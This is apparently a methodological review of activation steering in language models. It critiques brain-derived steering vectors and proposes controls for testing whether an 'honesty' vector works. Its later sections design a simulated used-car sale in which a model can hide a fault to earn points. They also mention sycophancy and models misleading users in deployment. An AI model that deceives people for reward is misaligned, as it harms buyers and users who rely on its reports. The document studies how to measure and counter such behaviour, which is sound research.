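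One might expect these numbers to be the average brain activity after each word. But single responses are very noisy, so Andric fitted a regression that predicts brain activity from three properties of the words, and stored the predictions instead. The properties are how common the word is, its part of speech, and how much a GPT model's embedding changes at that point in the story. The atlas entry for a word $w$ is then roughly

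$$\hat{y}_w = B f_w + b$$

where $f_w$ holds the word's average values for the three properties at three time lags. The recordings determine only $B$ and $b$, which are the same for every word. As the paper describes the method, two words with the same $f_w$ must get the same entry. If "funeral" and "picnic" are equally common nouns with equal changes in embedding, the atlas can't tell them apart, however differently the listeners' brains responded.

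Andric then used independent component analysis (ICA) to find 20 axes in the atlas. ICA recovers separate sources from an unknown mixture, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in one room. Here the sources are the text properties, which $B$ mixes together. If $B$ is the same for every word and loses none of the text properties, ICA gives each word the same scores whatever $B$ contains, even if someone fitted $B$ to random numbers. In that ideal case, the axes would contain no information from the brain.

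The procedure isn't quite ideal, because Andric fitted separate weights for different groups of recordings, which lets in some information from the brain. Measuring how much would require rebuilding the atlas from recordings shuffled relative to the words, a control Andric doesn't report.

The main axis is roughly what one would expect from the inputs. Across 13,632 words, its correlation with log word frequency is 0.51 (26% of the variance). This correlation fell to 0.19 when Andric left frequency out of the inputs. The axis's correlation with valence, the average pleasantness of a word, is 0.114 (1.3% of the variance). Andric treats this link as secondary, and even it may come from frequency, because common words tend to be slightly more pleasant.

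Another axis separates animate from inanimate words, even after controls for frequency, length and how surprising the words are. Those controls don't include part of speech, which was one of the inputs. Names and personal pronouns mostly refer to people, so part of speech could explain the separation.

Andric fitted a ridge regression to predict main-axis scores from the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, then steered the model by adding the resulting direction at layer 11. The table compares this direction with others. Effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), and perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model.

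| Direction | Shift towards common words | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-derived axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Average of 50 common words minus average of 50 rare words | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Text probe for word frequency | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | not reported |

The brain-derived vector clearly has an effect that a random vector doesn't. But a simple contrast between two word lists, which requires no brain scans, changed word frequency almost twice as much.

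Andric argues that the axes don't just recover statistics of the text, which would make the method circular. The brain-derived axis moved frequency in the right direction and lowered perplexity, while the text probe did the opposite on both measures. The axis is also almost at right angles to the word-list vector (a cosine of 0.01). Andric suggests that mapping through the brain isolates structure the text probe misses. Rebuilding the atlas without the GPT feature also produced very similar axes, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95.

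This reply isn't convincing. The rebuilt atlas shows that the axes don't depend on GPT, but its only remaining inputs were word frequency and part of speech, which are both properties of text. The failed text probe is a weak comparison, since another text method did better. Two vectors can point in different directions even when they come from the same source. Braun found that different wordings of the training prompts, all text, gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and that these directions worked about equally well. A vector computed as a difference between averages can also differ widely from a vector of regression weights computed from the same data.

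### A vector that corrects logical errors

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, by Xiao and colleagues, used fMRI from ten people who solved 70 logic problems. Each problem had three premises and a conclusion, which participants judged true or false by pressing one of two buttons. The problems used invented words, which keeps everyday word meanings from driving the results. For example, one asked whether Ken is pink if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon. Half the problems were syllogisms like this one, and the rest were about orderings, such as who is slower than whom.

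The researchers first fitted a ridge regression from a model's activations $r$ to each person's voxels $v$, with weights $W$ and an intercept $b$. Whenever the model got a problem wrong that the person had got right, they changed the activations to make $Wr$ more similar to the person's brain activity on that problem. They mostly measured similarity by the cosine, but the calculation is simpler with squared error, which worked nearly as well. The direction of steepest improvement is then

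$$W^\top (v - Wr) = W^\top (v - Wr - b) + W^\top b$$

The first term on the right is the part of the person's response to this problem that the map did not predict. The second term is the same for every problem of that type, and someone who wanted only the closest fit to the brain would leave it out. Xiao and colleagues found that including it improved the results, although it did very little by itself.

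They moved the activations in small steps, checked the model's answer every five steps, and stopped as soon as it was correct. With ten participants' scans to try, they could correct every error in all six models. When they replaced the scans with random data, they corrected significantly fewer errors within the same limits on how far the activations could move, and random directions also did worse.

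A success rate of 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the problems have only two possible answers, so pushing the model away from a wrong answer always pushes it towards the right one. The procedure also used the correct answer to decide when to stop.

### Reasoning, task type or the other answer

The paper's brain scores also raise doubt about whether the map captures reasoning or just the type of problem. When the researchers analysed syllogisms and orderings together, scores from the models' activations reached about 76% of the noise ceiling in brain areas linked to reasoning. Within either type, the figure fell to about 27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to brains and models both responding differently to the two types. Even untrained models scored above zero when the types were combined, but close to zero within one type.

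These figures are correlations divided by a ceiling of 0.26 to 0.30, although the paper calls them shares of the explainable variance. The underlying correlations are therefore about 0.20 with both types together and 0.08 within one type. Squaring them shows that they explain roughly 4% and 0.6% of the variance in the recordings.

Task type is unlikely to explain the steering, because Xiao and colleagues fitted a separate map for each type of problem. A map fitted only to syllogisms can't capture how syllogisms differ from ordering problems. The method also worked on scans from a different experiment, in which people compared shapes and textures, although it corrected only about 80% of errors there.

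It is harder to rule out that the vectors push the models towards whichever answer they didn't give. Xiao and colleagues applied a similar procedure to problems that the models had already got right. The smallest permitted change to the activations made 1.6% of these answers wrong, and the largest made 37.6% wrong. Directions from individual participants corrected between 52% and 86% of the wrong answers. The vectors therefore seem to favour the right answer to some extent, but the models may have been less sure of the answers they got wrong, which would make those answers easier to flip. The search also ran for up to 200 steps on wrong answers but only up to 50 on right ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that no conclusion follows from the flips of correct answers, because a person's brain activity could lie closer than the model's to the boundary between "true" and "false".

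This concern is greater when steering on new problems, where no scan is available. Xiao and colleagues averaged the successful directions for each type of problem and added the same vector every time. This improved four of the six models, while random directions didn't help. But if later layers respond roughly linearly, a constant vector moves every answer the same way, whether the conclusion is true or false.

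Such a push can improve accuracy without improving reasoning. Suppose a hypothetical model answers "true" too often, getting 95% of the true conclusions right but only 65% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 80% on a balanced test. A slight push towards "false" might change these figures to 90% and 80%, raising its accuracy to 85%. About two thirds of the problems in the scanner had true conclusions, so a model could have scored about 67% by always answering "true". Llama2-7B-Chat, one of the four models that improved, scored 71.4%.

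The simplest check is to report accuracy separately for true and false conclusions. The paper divides its fine-tuning results into eight kinds of problem, but each kind includes both true and false conclusions, so that breakdown can't reveal a bias toward either answer.

The best evidence that brain data does more than correct a general bias towards answering "true" comes from fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues trained ten models on the correct answers, with and without an extra objective that pulled their activations towards the brain data. Training on the answers alone should already correct the bias, but adding the brain data still improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points (0.5 to 6.4 for individual models). The paper's headline gain of up to 13 points comes from one model on a different kind of logic problem. It is the difference between the best of five training runs with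 brain data (83.7%) and the best of five without (70.5%).

Using random data in place of the scans also helped, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the brain, but the real scans helped significantly more. The researchers also replaced the scans with the correct answers, to test whether the scans were only supplying those answers. This did no better than random data. That suggests the scans supply more than the answers, but it isn't decisive, because a model already training on the answers has little to gain from seeing them again in another form.

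The scans could easily contain the answer. Participants gave it by pressing a button, and the areas that Xiao and colleagues analysed include the precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex. A better control would shuffle the scans among problems of the same type with the same correct answer. The shuffled scans would still contain information about the correct answer, but they would no longer match the steps of the particular problem. If they worked equally well, the vector would be encoding the answer.

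Even if the vector improves reasoning, it isn't evidence of what the participants wanted. They were all trying to judge conclusions correctly, so their aim never changed.

### A comparison vector built from choices

A value vector should change what a model chooses, and the most direct way to build one is from choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built one this way without brain data. They asked the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to choose between two gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random one, and repeated this 3,000 times.

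This procedure turns choices into a measure of preference. Suppose that $\pi(z)$ is how strongly the model favours gamble $z$, and that it swaps $z$ for a new gamble $z'$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}$$

Over many rounds, each gamble then comes up as the current choice in proportion to $\pi$. Zhu and colleagues regressed these estimates on the model's activations, recorded while it judged how appealing each gamble was, and used the regression weights as the steering vector. They compared it with an ordinary text vector, built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "gamble" with words such as "safety" and "caution". They scaled both vectors to the same length.

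The word vector had little effect on the model's choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Adding the choice vector made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. The choice vector also changed ratings of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, more than the word vector did. In free text, adding the choice vector made the model more likely to call misconduct a minor offence.

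The prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for the test lists the gamble as option A and the sure amount as option B. Whether they ever swapped the options needs checking. If they didn't, a vector that only made "A" more likely would look like a taste for risk. This couldn't explain all the results, because the ratings and the free text didn't involve these letters.

This study uses the model's own preferences, but a builder could adapt it to people. A person would make the choices, and the builder would derive one vector by fitting the model's activations for each gamble to those choices. The builder would derive a second vector from the person's brain activity while they considered the same gambles. If the second vector doesn't bring the model's choices closer to the person's new choices than the first does, the brain scans have added nothing to what the original choices provided.

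### Fix the vector before testing it

Suppose a builder has scanned Nora, who values honesty, and claims that the resulting vector carries this value. The first step to test this claim is to choose the layer and strength on one set of examples and keep them fixed for all later tests. With dozens of layers and several strengths available, some combination will usually produce the desired effect on any given test.

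Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured what happens to text-derived vectors under this rule in four models and for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour. Among the strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, Raj then picked the one with the largest effect, and tested the same settings on new data.

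The effects on behaviour carried over well between the two sets of data, with a correlation of 0.945. But a setting counted as surviving only if it also stayed within its limit on new benchmark questions. With the 1-point limit, 37.5% of the settings survived, compared with 72.7% for 3 points and 76.8% for 5. Some that survived still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. For Nora's vector, this means testing skills unrelated to honesty, since a model that gets worse at following a conversation may also get worse at deceiving anyone.

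### Compare it with random and shuffled-brain vectors

The builder next needs to show that the effect comes from this particular direction. Giving the vectors equal length isn't enough, because some directions disrupt a model much more than others of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead matched vectors by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts:

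$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $x$ is an unrelated prompt. The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11.

A vector against sycophancy, built from 128 pairs of contrasting examples, shifted Qwen3-14B's preference between two answers by 4.23 on a log-odds scale. The table shows how 320 control vectors of each kind compared.

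| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Share with a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 7.8% |
| Real pairs with randomly reversed labels | 4.12 | 25.3% |

The real vector had a clearly larger effect than the random directions, as almost any sensible vector would, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to everything of interest. But four of the 320 vectors with reversed labels had a larger effect than the real one, so it failed the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

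Vectors with reversed labels can still resemble the real one. If the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line, randomly reversing some of them leaves a remainder that still lies along that line, pointing one way or the other. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because the remainder along the line shrinks but so does everything else, and rescaling the vector restores its strength. All four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine of at least 0.80 to it.

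For Nora's vector, the equivalent control is to shuffle her brain readings among the texts and repeat the whole procedure. The builder should shuffle only among texts that match in length, word frequency, topic and general pleasantness. If the shuffled vectors work as well as the real one, the effect comes from those properties and not from her response to individual texts. Because of the problem that Luo and colleagues found, the builder should also report how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one, since a vector that does no better than near-copies of itself may still carry something specific.

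The number of shuffled vectors also limits how small the $p$-value can be. If $k$ of $N$ shuffled vectors do at least as well as the real one, the usual $p$-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 control vectors of each kind. After correction for three kinds of control, the lowest possible $p$-value was $3/101$, or about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01.

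Results also differ between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for particular tasks with others of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, and the others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, while three meaningful but wrong ones had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction had an effect of 0.18, so a builder who used no other control would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task. Nora's vector should therefore also be tested against vectors for other values, such as loyalty or politeness.

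### Compare it with what text can supply

A text-only vector for comparison should be built from the same texts and with the same fitting method as Nora's vector. Only the target should change, for example from her brain readings to other people's average ratings of how honest the behaviour in each text is. Both vectors also need the same $\kappa$. Otherwise, the brain vector could perform better or worse just because it is stronger or weaker. Andric's comparison is hard to interpret because Andric doesn't report that the brain-derived and word-list vectors had equal strength.

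The builder can also remove the text vector from the brain vector. If $t$ is the text vector scaled to length 1 and $v$ is the brain vector, then

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v - (v \cdot t)\,t$$

If $v_{\text{rest}}$ has no effect on the model's honesty, the text vector accounted for the result. If it does have an effect, $v_{\text{rest}}$ might still be a second text direction for the same thing, like the many directions Braun found. Only comparing it with several text vectors, built in different ways, can make that unlikely.

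*AxBench* (2025) argues that steering methods should also be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, on long answers and a wide range of concepts. A prompt is the easiest alternative to build here. Nora can describe in a paragraph when she thinks a lie is acceptable, and the builder can add it before the model's instructions. The vector would have to predict her judgements of new cases better than this prompt does.

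### Change the wording and the format

An effect that depends on particular wording is useless in a deployed model. The builder should ask the same question in several ways, swap the order of the answers, replace "true" and "false" with other labels, and leave out the word "honest". This applies the changed-words test to the model instead of the person. It would also expose vectors that bias the model towards one answer, a suspected problem in the logic study.

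A steering vector can work on average but fail on some prompts, so the results for individual prompts matter. Braun describes steering vectors that have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Steering is more reliable when the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found something similar in six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was the ratio

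$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of examples, and the denominator is the total variance within the groups. This ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with how strongly the vector steered each model. In simulated data where the researchers knew the true direction, it also closely tracked how well the vector recovered that direction.

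However, Bhattarai and Alhanai's *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The two studies may be compatible because they measured different things. The earlier study measured the size of the difference between the groups without comparing it to the variation within them. It also scored how well the output expressed a trait, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only preferences in multiple-choice questions.

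Another reason to treat the ratio cautiously with brain data is that a low value could come from noisy labels rather than a bad direction. Random labelling errors shorten a vector without changing its direction. If the labels are 70% accurate, the measured difference between the groups is 40% of its true size, and the ratio, which depends on the square of that difference, falls by at least 84%.

Multiple-choice results can also mislead. Raj found that vectors that worked on such questions transferred unevenly to free text. Luo and colleagues had human raters judge free text from two models, and the ratings supported an improvement in correcting false claims for only one. The researchers could not rely on an automatic judge because its ratings matched the human ones too poorly. A fluent evasion can look like candour, so to test for a value like honesty, the builder needs human raters who don't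 know which answers came from the steered model.

### Make honesty cost something

Almost any model will say that it prefers the truth when lying has no advantage. The builder can find out how strong this preference is by charging for it. Suppose that the model sells used cars in a simulated shop, with instructions to earn as many points as possible. One car has a hidden fault, and mentioning it costs $C$ points. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering, a simple model of its choices is

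$$\log\frac{P(\text{mention})}{P(\text{hide})} = a + m\alpha - kC$$

Here $a$ is the model's initial preference for mentioning the fault, $m$ is the effect of the vector, and $k$ is how much each point matters to the choice. The model is equally likely to do either when

$$C^* = \frac{a + m\alpha}{k}$$

With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.1$, the unsteered model switches to hiding the fault at 10 points. If steering adds 1.5 to the preference for honesty, the model switches at 25 points, so the vector raises the threshold by 15 points.

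A higher switching point can also come from a lower $k$. If the vector did nothing for honesty but halved $k$ to 0.05, the model would switch at 20 points because it was less sensitive to points in general. The builder can detect this by varying the number of points at stake and estimating $k$ separately with and without steering. The builder can also offer choices unrelated to honesty, such as a red car or a blue one for different numbers of points. A vector for honesty shouldn't affect how the model trades colour against points.

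Some trials should reward honesty. For example, a buyer might offer a bonus for a full list of faults. If steering makes the model less likely to mention the fault when doing so earns points, the vector probably encodes something like a dislike of earning points.

These penalties are artificial, since a language model loses nothing when its score drops. The test is still useful because the same kind of conflict arises in deployment, when a model can complete a task faster or please a user more by misleading someone.

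To test whether the vector is specific to Nora, the builder would give her similar choices with real money, leaving out any used to build the vector. Her switching points should be closer to those of the model steered with her vector than to those of the model steered with someone else's. If both vectors match her switching points equally well, they encode what most people think about honesty.

### Separate talking about a value from acting on it

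The risk-preference study gives a reason to test separately how a vector changes what a model says and what it does. The choice vector changed the model's ratings of risky activities most at layer 8, but its choices between gambles most at layer 39. A builder who picked the layer using ratings could end up with a model that describes risks differently but makes the same choices. A vector built from the contrast between risk and safety words represented the topic of risk well but barely affected the choices.

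Test cases are most useful when a vector for the topic of honesty should have a different effect from a vector for honesty itself.

| Situation | If the vector encodes the topic | If the vector encodes the value |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes about a day at the beach | Honesty comes up for no reason | The story stays much the same |
| The model sells a car with a hidden fault | More phrases such as "to be honest" | More mentions of the fault |
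| The model must report a car's mileage as a number, and a false one earns more | Little change | More true numbers |

The mileage case is especially informative because the answer contains no words about honesty. The car sale is useful because a dishonest seller has good reason to claim he is honest. If raters or an automatic judge score the sales pitch by how honest it sounds, a topic vector could get a high score even if the seller hides the car's faults.

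A vector might also change how the model acts without changing how it talks about honesty. The steered model would report the true mileage but rate honesty no higher than before. For someone who cares about what the model does, this is a better result than a change in talk alone, but it could also mean that the vector makes the model more literal or less inclined to work out what would benefit it. Tasks in which honesty requires initiative, such as volunteering a fault that nobody asked about, would help distinguish greater honesty from these other effects.

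Nora may also act against what she says. She might sincerely endorse honesty and still understate the mileage by a few thousand miles when she sells her own car. A vector fitted to her brain activity while she makes such choices could reproduce the lie, and it would pass the comparison with her choices because it did. So the builder has to decide in advance whether the model should match what she does or what she endorses, and include cases where the two differ.
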